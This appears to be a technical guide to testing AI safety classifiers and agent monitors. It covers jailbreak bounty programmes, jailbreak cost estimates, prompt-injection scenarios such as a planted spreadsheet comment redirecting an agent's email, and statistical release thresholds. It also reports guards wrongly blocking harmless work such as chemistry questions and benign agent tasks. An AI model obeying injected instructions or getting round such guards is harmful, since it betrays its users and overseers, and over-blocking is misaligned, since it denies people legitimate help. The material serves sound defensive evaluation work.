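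Li and Liu's detector, InjecGuard, did better than the others on NotInject and on average. To create extra training data, they fed single tokens to an early version of the detector, collected the ones it wrongly flagged, and had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing one, two or three of them. This kept the test set itself out of training, but they gave GPT-4o-mini the same instructions they had used to write NotInject. The extra training data therefore came from the same generator as the test, much as in Shire and Kim's experiment, where the gains didn't carry over to other prompts. InjecGuard's gain on NotInject may be real, but it needs to be confirmed on harmless text written by people.

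General guardrails now make few errors on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite wrongly blocked 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word (1.77%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.62%). Qwen3Guard blocked none of the sentences with one trigger word and four of those with three. ShieldGemma blocked none at any level, but Young's results suggest this is because it is lenient, since it also let through many harmful prompts. The set has been public since 2024, so some of these models may also have trained on it.

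### One classifier, four false positive rates

The clearest evidence that a false positive rate depends on the benign set comes from Sharma and colleagues. They ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on ordinary chats, chats about chemistry, and the chemistry questions from two exam benchmarks, MMLU and the graduate-level GPQA.

| Benign set | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38% |
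| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry requests from public chats | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The two chat figures count only the refusals that the classifiers added to the main model's own. Even so, the rate is almost 70 times as high for GPQA questions as for ordinary conversations. If the ceiling were 1%, the classifiers would pass on the first set and fail on the other three.

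Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers were too weak to understand difficult chemistry, because larger ones blocked fewer of these questions while catching the same share of attacks. Future classifiers may therefore do better, but this one still blocks chemists' harmless questions. Ordinary traffic contains too few hard chemistry questions for an average to reveal the problem. A release criterion should specify the benign test set, and a product for scientists needs a technical set with its own limit on the share of questions blocked.

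### Paying people to break a classifier

A live test lets attackers see the classifier's reactions and change their approach. Sharma and colleagues ran one through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. The aim was to find a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, because a person with no expertise would need help with many steps of a dangerous process. The test worked as follows:

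1. Anthropic gave attackers ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and offered up to $15,000 for answers to all ten.
2. A helpful-only model answered each question, and a language model turned the answers into a rubric, a list of the key information they contained.
3. Attackers submitted a jailbreak with its answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much on the rubric as the average helpful-only answer.
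4. For most of the programme, attackers learned which answers had passed and could try once more.

Of 405 people invited, about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail. When full detail was required, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

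One reported attack seemed to succeed, but Anthropic traced the result to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The bug was in the software around the classifier, so a fixed set of text cases would never have exposed it.

The result is weaker evidence about a product, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for anyone to ship it. The result also depended heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports answered the hardest and more than 30 answered the easiest. Many of the best reports scored well by exploiting the grading, with vague rewordings of the question or very long answers that happened to mention rubric items. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the grading was the weakest part of the system.

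Cunningham and colleagues used a similar test, with eight target questions, on four later systems. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of the questions at half the detail, and they divide the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries attackers sent.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
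|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The counts are too small to rank the systems with much confidence. If the production system were no better than the two-stage one, attackers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If it were no better than the oldest system in the table, the chance would have been about 12%. The tests also changed over time. In the later ones, attackers could earn up to $35,000, four of the questions were replaced, and attackers received sample questions with rubrics, which should have made success more likely.

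The person who found the one vulnerability in the production system reported 30 hours of work, while all the attackers together spent about 1,736 hours. The first figure is the more relevant one for a developer who wants to know how long a skilled person needs, though with a single success it is barely an estimate. The second measures the effort of the whole search. Davies gives figures that vary just as widely for universal jailbreaks in the UK institute's tests. The time needed to find one rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models, but the testers eventually succeeded against every system.

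Whether red-teaming finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who does it. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Why old attacks flatter a new classifier

Live tests are slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to save the attacks and rerun them on the next version. Sharma and colleagues replayed a 10% sample of the prompts from their bounty programme. About 14% of the sampled prompts got a harmful answer from the main model without classifiers, compared with 0.5% with both classifiers in place. An improved version, which blocked far less ordinary traffic, did better still. But nobody had attacked the improved version directly, so Sharma and colleagues warn that its result may not be fully representative.

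Recorded attacks show where people looked for weaknesses in the old classifier. They kept working on approaches that seemed promising and dropped those the classifier blocked. Suppose retraining fixes a weakness to role-play but creates one to a certain kind of translation. The recorded attacks include many role-play prompts and hardly any translations, because translation didn't work before. The new classifier will score very well on these attacks, but an attacker who tries that kind of translation will get through.

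Many recorded prompts are also harmless after an attacker rewords them. In the replay, even the helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts, so a miss rate calculated over all of them would make a system with no safeguards look 84% secure. A fair miss rate counts only the prompts that work on an unprotected model. On that basis, the two classifiers stopped roughly 97% of the attacks, compared with 99.5% when every prompt is counted.

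If the recorded attacks include only those that beat the old classifier, they also exaggerate the improvement, because the old classifier's miss rate on them is 100% by construction. Recorded attacks are still useful as a regression set, but passing it is weak evidence that the new classifier has no new weaknesses. Attackers who adapt have often defeated defences that passed fixed tests.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

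FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, combined elements of both approaches in July 2026. It broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote software to recombine them (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the test used 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI ran them on four leading models under the same conditions. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

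Anthropic similarly defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that works on the vast majority of queries in a domain, but it reports finding none if no attack got answers to every target question. FAR.AI would count an attack that got answers to seven of eight questions as a universal jailbreak, while Cunningham and colleagues would list it as a high-risk vulnerability. Two developers who each report finding no universal jailbreak may therefore be making quite different claims.

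FAR.AI reports that finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. That figure is a statistical lower bound, so it depends on how long FAR.AI searched as well as how strong the models are. If 1,000 independent random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 330 such attacks would work. Another 1,000 failures would roughly double the minimum cost without any change to the model. The dollar cost also depends on what the developer charges for queries, so a price rise would make a model look harder to break.

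The expert-guided attacks show how much a fixed test depends on the person who builds it. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations (63 of 1,000) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% (385 of 500) of those guided by an expert. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8% to about 46%. The models and their safeguards were the same in both tests, so a developer who reported only the random result would have greatly understated the risk from a knowledgeable attacker.

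Even the expert's attacks were not fully adaptive. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave says that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, because attackers who watch each refusal and adjust can go further. FAR.AI has also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers can already defend against. Failing it is therefore strong evidence of a preventable weakness, but a model that passes may still be insecure.

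### Using these results in a release criterion

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. But the different tests support different kinds of criteria, and developers can avoid some mistakes by keeping them separate.

A fixed set can test a release criterion stated as rates, such as "the classifier misses at most 5% of attacks from withheld families and blocks at most 1% of benign chemistry questions". Running it on every candidate takes little effort, and because each candidate is tested on the same cases, it is the best way to compare two versions or find a weak cell in the grid. The measured miss rate applies only to attacks like those in the set, and attackers can use others.

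A live test supports a criterion about effort, such as "no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours of paid attacks". In 1,736 hours of work on Anthropic's production system, participants found no attack that got answers to all eight questions. If discoveries happen at random and at a steady rate, that result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one such attack per 580 hours, which is about 15 weeks of work for one person or one week for a team of 15. Whether this is enough protection depends on which attackers the developer is worried about, and the estimate covers only attackers as skilled as the participants.

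A standard set of attacks like FAR.AI's is most useful to someone choosing between models from different companies, because each company's own tests use different questions and definitions. Passing it can also be a minimum requirement for every candidate before the developer pays people to attack it.

Fixing the weaknesses found in a live test produces a new classifier that nobody has attacked. Rerunning the fixed test sets will show whether the changes made the classifier worse on known cases, but only another round of live attacks can test whether they introduced new weaknesses.

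## How is an agentic test set built?

A classifier that watches an agent needs a different kind of test from one that screens prompts. An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, or by following instructions hidden in a file or web page it reads. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that splits the theft of passwords and keys into four requests, each presented as part of a routine security audit. No single request is clearly malicious, so a classifier that judged them one at a time might allow all four. Hidden instructions are also hard for classifiers built for chat to detect. In Fomin's comparison, for example, LlamaGuard had low recall on them.

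An agentic test set is made of records, each containing the user's request, the agent's tool calls and what each tool returns. Builders have to decide what to label, whether to replay saved records or run an agent live, and which parts of the agent's environment to hide from the developers.

### One office task, three records

Suppose a user asks an office agent to send the quarterly sales sheet to the company's outside accountant. In the benign record, the agent finds the accountant's email address in the contacts, opens the sheet and emails it. In the harmful record, someone has planted a comment in the sheet that gives a false new address for the accountant, and the agent sends the sheet there.

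Both records end with the agent emailing a sales sheet to an outside address. A classifier that is given only this last step can't distinguish them, because they differ in where the address came from.

The builders should add a record of a resisted attack, in which the agent reads the planted comment, ignores it and uses the address in the contacts. This record contains an attack but no harm, so a classifier that reacts only to the planted text will wrongly block it.

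*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates training data in much the same way. The software writes a record with one unsafe step, keeps everything before that step, and rewrites the rest in two versions. In one, the agent refuses the risky action. In the other, it recognises the risk and finishes the task safely. A separate benign record uses the same tools, so that a guard can't treat the use of a tool as a sign of danger. A test set needs the same contrasts between unsafe and safe records.

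### Labelling a step or a whole record

Builders can label each step as safe or unsafe, or give the whole record one label. *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes a family of guard models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, connects the two with a simple rule. For a record of *n* steps,

$$\text{record unsafe} \iff \text{step } i \text{ is unsafe for at least one } i \in \{1, \dots, n\}$$

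Under this rule the harmful office record is unsafe because of its last step, and the resisted record is safe.

The rule is harder to apply when harm builds up gradually. In the audit example, reasonable people could disagree about which of the four requests was the first unsafe one. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding any plan that doesn't have exactly one designated unsafe step. This makes their labels cleaner, but the data leaves out cases in which the harm is spread over several steps.

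A whole-record label suits an audit after the agent has finished, but a classifier that has to decide before each tool call needs step labels. A classifier can do well at one task and poorly at the other. When Zheng and colleagues tested the smallest AgentDoG model on single actions, it caught 98.8% of the unsafe ones but wrongly flagged 73.5% of the safe ones. AgentDoG had trained on complete records, so it had little exposure to incomplete ones.

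The choice of unit also changes what an error rate means. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of safe steps, and its errors are independent. On a benign record of nine steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{9} \approx 8.6\%$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 40% of harmless 50-step records. A 1% limit on false positives is far stricter per record than per step, so developers have to specify which one a release criterion uses.

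Language models often do much of the labelling, because long records take people a long time to read. ATBench, the test set that accompanies AgentDoG, has 500 records that average about nine turns each, and half of them are unsafe. Four language models labelled each record. All four agreed on 273, and people checked a fifth of those. Two people reviewed each of the other 227, and a third person settled any disagreement.

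This procedure is careful, but three of the four labelling models are also among the models tested. GPT-5.2, which scored 90.0%, would be right on all 273 unanimous records (54.6% of the test) if it simply repeated its earlier verdicts. The advantage doesn't guarantee a good result, since QwQ-32B, from the same family as another labeller, scored only 63.0%. Still, a tester who wants a fair comparison with a general model should keep that model off the labelling panel.

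### Saved records and live runs

Testing on saved records takes few resources, and comparisons are fair because every classifier judges the same actions. But a saved record doesn't include what the agent would have done if the classifier had blocked an action. The agent might give up, finish the task safely or find another way to cause the same harm. In a live run, the classifier can stop an action, and the agent continues from there.

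A live test needs a measure of blocked harm and a measure of lost work. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. If it is *A₀* without the classifier and *A₁* with it, the share of harm blocked is

$$\frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

Task success is the share of benign tasks that the agent completes, and its fall shows the cost of the classifier.

Zheng and colleagues tested several guards both ways. For the live runs, they used one agent model and changed only the guard. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are simulated environments containing hidden instructions meant to divert the agent from its task.

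| Guard | Accuracy, whole records | Accuracy, single actions | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn | Task success, AgentDojo | Task success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.1% | 21.2% | 89.7% | 73.3% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 76.4% | 60.8% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 85.3% | 70.0% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% | 92.8% | 70.0% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% | 1.2% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 66.7% |

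ShieldAgent-THU scores five points higher than TS-Guard on whole records but lets through many more attacks when run live. Accuracy on single actions ranks the three guards in the same order as their live results, which makes sense because the live guards had to judge one action at a time.

Even a classifier that does well on single actions can fail to prevent harm in live runs. ShieldAgent-THU caught 96.4% of the unsafe actions in saved records, but in live runs it blocked only 28% of the harm in AgentDojo and 6% in AgentDyn. The agent may have tried again after a block, or its actions may have looked different from the saved ones.

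Averages can also hide large differences between test environments. Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard cut attack success by 77.3% across the two environments, while task success fell by 2.8 points. But StepGuard blocked 95% of the harm in AgentDojo, where task success rose by one point, and only 56% in AgentDyn, where task success fell by 6.6 points.

Guards interfered with benign tasks most clearly on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which the users themselves make harmful requests. ShieldAgent-THU had the best safety result, lowering the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 1.3, but it also lowered completion of benign tasks from 70.9% to 18.7%. With StepGuard, the score for malicious behaviour was 3.4 and completion of benign tasks was 52.8%.

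A live result also depends on the agent. In AgentDojo, about three quarters of the attacks failed without a guard. An agent that resisted more of them would make any guard look better, so testers should always report the attack success rate both with and without the guard.

### Measuring the delay before detection

A correct verdict is no use if it arrives after the agent has sent the email. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, measure timing with two marks on each of 1,139 records. One is the turn *t_s* at which the first sign of danger appears, and the other is the turn *t_h* at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. The monitor reads the record turn by turn, and its first decision to stop comes at turn *t*. The timing is right if

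$$t_s \le t < t_h$$

and the delay is *t* − *t_s*. In the harmful office record, *t_s* is the turn in which the agent reads the planted comment, and *t_h* is the turn in which it sends the email. Stopping the agent while it looks up the accountant would be too early, since nothing has gone wrong yet.

Sun and colleagues tested 16 general language models. The best, GPT-4o, stopped the agent at the right time and named the right risk in 40.74% of records. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 46.6% of records, while no model stopped it too late in more than 1.4%. An ordinary recall figure would count many of those early stops as successes.

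GPT-4o had also been the main annotator of the two marks. A second model and human reviewers checked its annotations, but its 1.3-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro could come from being scored against its own annotations.

Many of the early stops may be reactions to alarming words. When Sun and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones, the open models largely lost their ability to intervene, while the leading closed models kept more of it. NotInject exposes the same weakness in prompt injection detectors. Every record in PASTABench heads towards harm, so a developer would also need records of safe work to measure how often a monitor interrupts it.

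### What to withhold

Even a new record may have several parts that resemble the classifier's training data, and each could reveal the correct label.

| What to withhold | In the office example | What the classifier might otherwise learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The email and spreadsheet programs | That certain tools usually appear in harmful records |
| Environment | The company, its files and its contacts | Which names and addresses belong to attackers |
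| Attack goals | Sending the sheet to an outsider | How to spot leaks, but not deletions or payments |
| Record format | The way the log sets out calls and results | Quirks of one layout or one generator |
| Agent model | The model that chose each step | How one model behaves after an attack has worked |

The environment is the easiest of these to leak by accident. Suppose the builders invent 40 companies and generate 50 records of the accountant task in each, half of them harmful. Within a company, the accountant's address and the attacker's address never change. The builders then put a random 20% of the 2,000 records in the test set, so each company supplies about ten test records and 40 training records.

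A classifier can now memorise the attackers' 40 addresses and get every test record right, without checking where any address came from. On records from a 41st company, it would recognise neither address and do no better than chance. The builders should instead put all the records from 32 companies in the training data and all those from the other eight in the test set. A check for near-duplicate text might miss the problem, because the records could differ in everything except the address.

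The available evidence suggests that tools seen in training do little to inflate test scores. AgentDoG did well on ATBench, which draws its tools from a library of 2,292 that shares none with AgentDoG's training data. Zheng and colleagues removed 186 of their 3,000 training examples because a tool's description closely resembled one in a benchmark. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, so the overlap hadn't inflated the score.

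They also withheld risk sources from training, meaning the ways that danger enters a record, such as a jailbreak or a corrupted tool result. A guard trained on two sources scored 74.9% on ATBench records from the other six, compared with 76.8% for a guard trained on all eight and 49.6% for the untrained base model. This is encouraging, but their generator follows ATBench's own scheme of tools and risk types, so the test records were built much like the training data even though their risk sources were new.

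### Changing the agent model

Feng and colleagues trained their BraveGuard models on records from OpenClaw, a computer-use agent that can work with files, terminals and browsers. They drew 28 risk categories from 110 research papers and wrote 7,308 tasks for OpenClaw to attempt. They tested BraveGuard on a separate benchmark, AgentHazard, by running its tasks through OpenClaw with four language models.

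The paper's headline result is that BraveGuard averaged 82.38% accuracy on the GPT-5.5 records, compared with 38.79% for existing guards. The published percentages fit a test of 263 records per agent model, which makes it possible to work out how many were unsafe. The table does this for the BraveGuard version built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Guard, one of three versions.

| Agent model | Unsafe records | Accuracy | Recall | Safe records wrongly flagged |
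|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 83.7% | 91.3% | 26 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 81.4% | 80.2% | 12 of 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 5 of 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 87.5% | 87.7% | 5 of 36 |

A guard that flagged everything would have reached 74.1% accuracy on the GPT-5.5 records, which makes 82.38% much less impressive. On the Gemini records, the same guard would have beaten BraveGuard. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the agents usually complied with the harmful tasks, leaving few safe records.

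Recall and the false positive rate are more informative. BraveGuard caught 91.3% of the unsafe records from GPT-5.5 but only 80.2% of those from Claude, although both agents had the same tasks. A developer who tested only on GPT-5.5 records would have underestimated the miss rate on Claude's by more than half. The false positive rate seems to vary too, from about 14% to 38%, though the counts are small.

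### The same case in another format

A classifier can fail on a familiar danger because the record looks different from those in its training data. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "unseen". The test may use a kind of input that never appeared in training, such as an agent record given to a guard trained on prompts. It may also contain familiar agent records in a new log format, apply a new safety policy, involve a new kind of danger, or combine familiar features in a new way.

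To train a guard for such changes, they took 1,000 public safety cases and presented them as prompts, replies, conversations, and records of single agents and groups of agents. They chose their development data from the original 1,000 cases, so all versions of a case stay together. The resulting guard, UniGuard, is a small model based on Qwen3Guard.

| Guard | F1 on ATBench | F1 on PolicyGuardBench | F1 on DynaBench |
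|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B (before training) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| PolicyGuard, 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| AgentDoG, 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |

PolicyGuardBench tests whether an agent broke a stated policy, and DynaBench applies changing policies to conversations. PolicyGuard scores highest on the benchmark it was built for but fails almost completely on ATBench. UniGuard shows no such drop, and training barely changed its results on ordinary prompts and replies.

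About half of ATBench's records are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 66.7, slightly above UniGuard's. UniGuard doesn't necessarily flag everything, but its F1 alone can't rule out that it has very little ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a confidence threshold carries over to new formats. They set the threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of development cases itself and pass the rest to a reviewer. On ATBench, the guard decided 73% of cases when its training included the part that corrects confidence scores, but only 34% when that part was left out. A team with enough reviewers for one case in five would have received about two in three from the uncorrected guard.

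### Have these guards been tested on unseen data?

Agentic test sets are often only partly separate from the training data. AgentDoG's test set, ATBench, used tools that were absent from the training data, but the same pipeline produced both sets of records under the same classification of risks. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 31 points on ATBench, compared with 23 on R-Judge and about 20 on ASSE-Safety, two collections of agent records that other researchers built. The other two AgentDoG versions also gained most on ATBench. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to the outside tests, but the ATBench results overstated it.

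BraveGuard's AgentHazard test withheld the tasks but used the same agent software as the training data. BraveGuard and AgentHazard also share a first author. Feng and colleagues ran a better test on ATBench in its original format, a format BraveGuard had never trained on. BraveGuard reached 86.4% accuracy and 95.2% recall. They attribute its shortfall of about one point against two AgentDoG models mainly to format, but their comparison omits the AgentDoG version that scored 92.8%.

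Both projects published enough results to compare one guard from each on three benchmarks. Each cell below gives recall, then the false positive rate calculated from the published scores.

| Guard | ATBench (same generator as AgentDoG's training data) | AgentHazard with GPT-5.5 (same agent software as BraveGuard's) | R-Judge (independent of both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6%, 21% | 60.5%, 22% | 97.3%, 15% |
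| BraveGuard, Qwen3-Guard-8B | 95.2%, 22% | 91.3%, 38% | 91.2%, 80% |

AgentDoG missed about two in five unsafe OpenClaw records, a weakness not apparent from its ATBench score. BraveGuard flagged four-fifths of the safe records in R-Judge. An unfamiliar format can't be the whole explanation, because BraveGuard did well on ATBench, whose format was also unfamiliar. R-Judge may use a different definition of unsafe behaviour, or include kinds of safe behaviour that BraveGuard's training data lacked.

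A large drop on a new version of a benchmark doesn't prove overfitting. The 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG model scored 92.8% on the original ATBench and 61.9% when Zheng and colleagues tested it on a version with 1,000 records. GPT-5.2 is a useful comparison because it wasn't built from AgentDoG's training data. Its F1 was 90.7 in AgentDoG's test and 66.5 in the test by Pham and colleagues, while AgentDoG's fell from 93.0 to 71.1. Both models lost more than 20 points, so harder records or different instructions probably explain most of the drop.

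The most convincing test of StepGuard used records from NVIDIA's Nemotron-AIQ collection, which came from a different agent system. After training, Zheng and colleagues selected 100 records and labelled each by hand according to what the agent actually did. A quarter of the records contained an attack that had caused no unsafe action, like the office record in which the agent resisted the attack. StepGuard classified 82% of the records correctly, compared with 57% for AgentDoG and 56% for TS-Guard. It caught 88% of the unsafe records but wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones, which would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

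## How many cases does a release threshold need, and how often may the set be used?

A test of 100 records, like the hand-labelled one for StepGuard, can show that one guard is much better than another, but it can't show that a guard misses fewer than 1% of attacks. Even if a guard caught 100 attacks out of 100, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

To claim with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of attacks, developers need to test it on at least 299 independent attacks if it catches them all, and on more if it misses any. Reusing the set raises that number, but not by much if the developers learn only whether each candidate classifier passed. Once they read the attacks that got through, they need new attacks for the next test.

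### Zero misses in 299 cases

Suppose a classifier misses a share *p* of attacks, and a tester draws *n* attacks independently. The chance that the classifier catches all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With any higher miss rate, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. Setting *p* to 1% gives *n* = 298.1, so the test needs 299 cases. A claim of "under 5%" needs 59 cases, and "under 0.1%" needs 2,995. As a shortcut, the bound is about 3/*n*. On a set of 52 dangerous actions, like the one Anthropic used for auto mode, even a perfect score would only show that the miss rate is below about 5.6%.

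If the classifier misses *x* cases, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *x* or fewer misses is 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With 3 misses in 500, the observed rate is 0.6%, but the upper bound is about 1.5%.

### Why the criterion should apply to the bound

If a developer applied a 1% ceiling to the observed rate, up to four misses in 500 would count as a pass. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1.2% would pass about 28% of the time. The developer could also make the test easier by shrinking it. With only 50 attacks, a classifier that misses 3% would get a perfect score about 22% of the time. If the ceiling applied to the upper bound instead, even a perfect score on a test that small would not pass.

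*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes software that applies this rule to every new version of a model. The software compares the whole confidence interval with the limit, so the result can be true, false or unknown. With 3 misses in 500 cases, the result for "the miss rate is under 1%" is unknown. The user decides in advance whether unknown counts as a pass, and for a safety classifier it should count as a failure.

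The usual textbook error bar gives the wrong bound here because it assumes that the observed rate follows a normal distribution, which works badly when there are few misses. For 3 misses in 500 cases, it gives an upper bound of about 1.2% instead of 1.5%, and for no misses it gives zero, however small the test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, but when misses are rare, even 500 cases are too few.

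Good classifiers often fail when the criterion is applied to the upper bound. The table shows how many attacks a test needs for the upper bound to stay under 1%, and how often a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass.

| Misses allowed | Attacks needed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

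A developer who tests with 299 attacks would reject this classifier about four times in five, although it is twice as good as the criterion requires. The extra cases in the later rows mainly reduce the chance of that mistake.

The same formula works for false positives. Sharma and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.38% on 5,000 conversations, or 19 blocks, which gives an upper bound of about 0.56%.

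A release criterion often has several parts, such as a limit for each kind of harm. If the classifier must pass all of them, the tester can use the 95% bound for each part without a correction, because a classifier that breaks any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that part. But each part needs its own cases. In the earlier grid with 25 cases per cell, a cell with no misses only shows that its miss rate is below about 11%.

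### Ten rewordings of one request

All these numbers assume independent cases. Suppose a set has 1,000 prompts, made of ten rewordings each of 100 requests. A classifier that misses one rewording will probably miss others of the same request. If *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, the set carries about as much information as this many independent prompts:

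$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1000}{1+9\times 0.5} \approx 182$$

With no misses on 182 independent prompts, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1.6%, so the set can't support a claim of "under 1%". With no misses on 1,000 prompts, the bound would be 0.3%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on real tests. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500. When Miller grouped the versions of each question, the standard error was 1.88 times as large. The formula above then gives a correlation of about 0.28, which means the 2,500 questions were worth about 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large. Running one prompt several times through a guard that samples its answers creates the same kind of group, and *evalci* (2026), a software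 library for analysing evaluations, accounts for these groups too.

Miller's correction estimates the correlation from the results, so it fails when there are no misses to compare. It is safer to count requests instead of prompts, and to count a request as missed if any of its rewordings gets through. If none of the 100 requests gets through, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3%. This bound doesn't require a guess about the correlation, and it is closer to the risk from an attacker who can try ten rewordings.

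### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

Miller treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For an attack set, that population is whatever the builders sampled from, such as the output of one program or the work of one group of red-teamers. The bound doesn't apply to techniques nobody has thought of, because they aren't in that population.

Suppose 5% of next year's attacks use new techniques and the classifier misses them all. Even if it misses just under 1% of the rest, its overall miss rate will be close to 6%. Adding more attacks from the old source to the test set would make the 1% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't measure the misses on new techniques. The share of attacks that use a new technique is also likely to grow once attackers learn that it works.

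### Choosing the threshold

A bound on the miss rate holds for one classifier at one threshold, so developers have to choose the threshold on development data before the test. The US FDA has a similar rule in its guidance on software that helps radiologists find abnormalities. The agency tells manufacturers to fix the measures and the scoring process before the evaluation starts, and recommends a protocol that states which results would count as a success.

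Suppose a tester sets the threshold at the third-highest score among 200 benign test prompts. Exactly two prompts score above it, so the reported false positive rate is 1%. Any classifier would get the same figure, however bad it was, so the figure doesn't measure the classifier's quality. On new prompts from the same source, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.1%.

Choosing a separate threshold for each test set is worse. Suppose 1% of ordinary chats score above 0.3, while 1% of harmless security questions score above 0.9. Setting the thresholds at 0.3 and 0.9 would give a 1% false positive rate on both sets. But the operator of a live service needs one threshold for all traffic. A threshold of 0.3 might block a fifth of the security questions, while 0.9 would miss every attack in ordinary chats that scores between 0.3 and 0.9. Because no single threshold gives all the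 reported results, Gate AI followed good practice in using one threshold for all its benchmarks.

### What each further test costs

*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) says the strict rule for reuse is to run the final test once per set or hide the result from the developers completely, though teams often find both options impractical. If developers test several candidates on one set, a bad one is more likely to pass by luck, as in the example of the 200 candidates, so each test has to be stricter.

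How much stricter the test must be depends on how many different candidates the developers could have built in response to the results. Renggli and colleagues worked this out for 32 tests, about one a day for a month. If the developers see no results, there are 32 possible candidates. If they learn after each test whether the candidate passed, the number roughly doubles with each test and reaches about 4.3 billion. But if the tester retires the set as soon as a candidate passes, the developers can only have seen failures before each test, so the number is 32 again. As a compromise, Dwork and colleagues describe retiring the set after a fixed number of passes.

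To keep the total chance of passing a bad classifier at 5%, the tester divides that 5% by the number of possible candidates. The table applies this rule to a test that allows no misses and is used to claim a miss rate under 1%. The last column gives the chance that a very good classifier, with a true miss rate of 0.1%, passes any one test.

| Rule | Possible candidates | Attacks needed | Chance that a very good classifier passes |
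|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 1 | 299 | 74% |
| 32 tests, results hidden or set retired at the first pass | 32 | 643 | 53% |
| 32 tests, set retired at the third pass | 5,488 | 1,155 | 31% |
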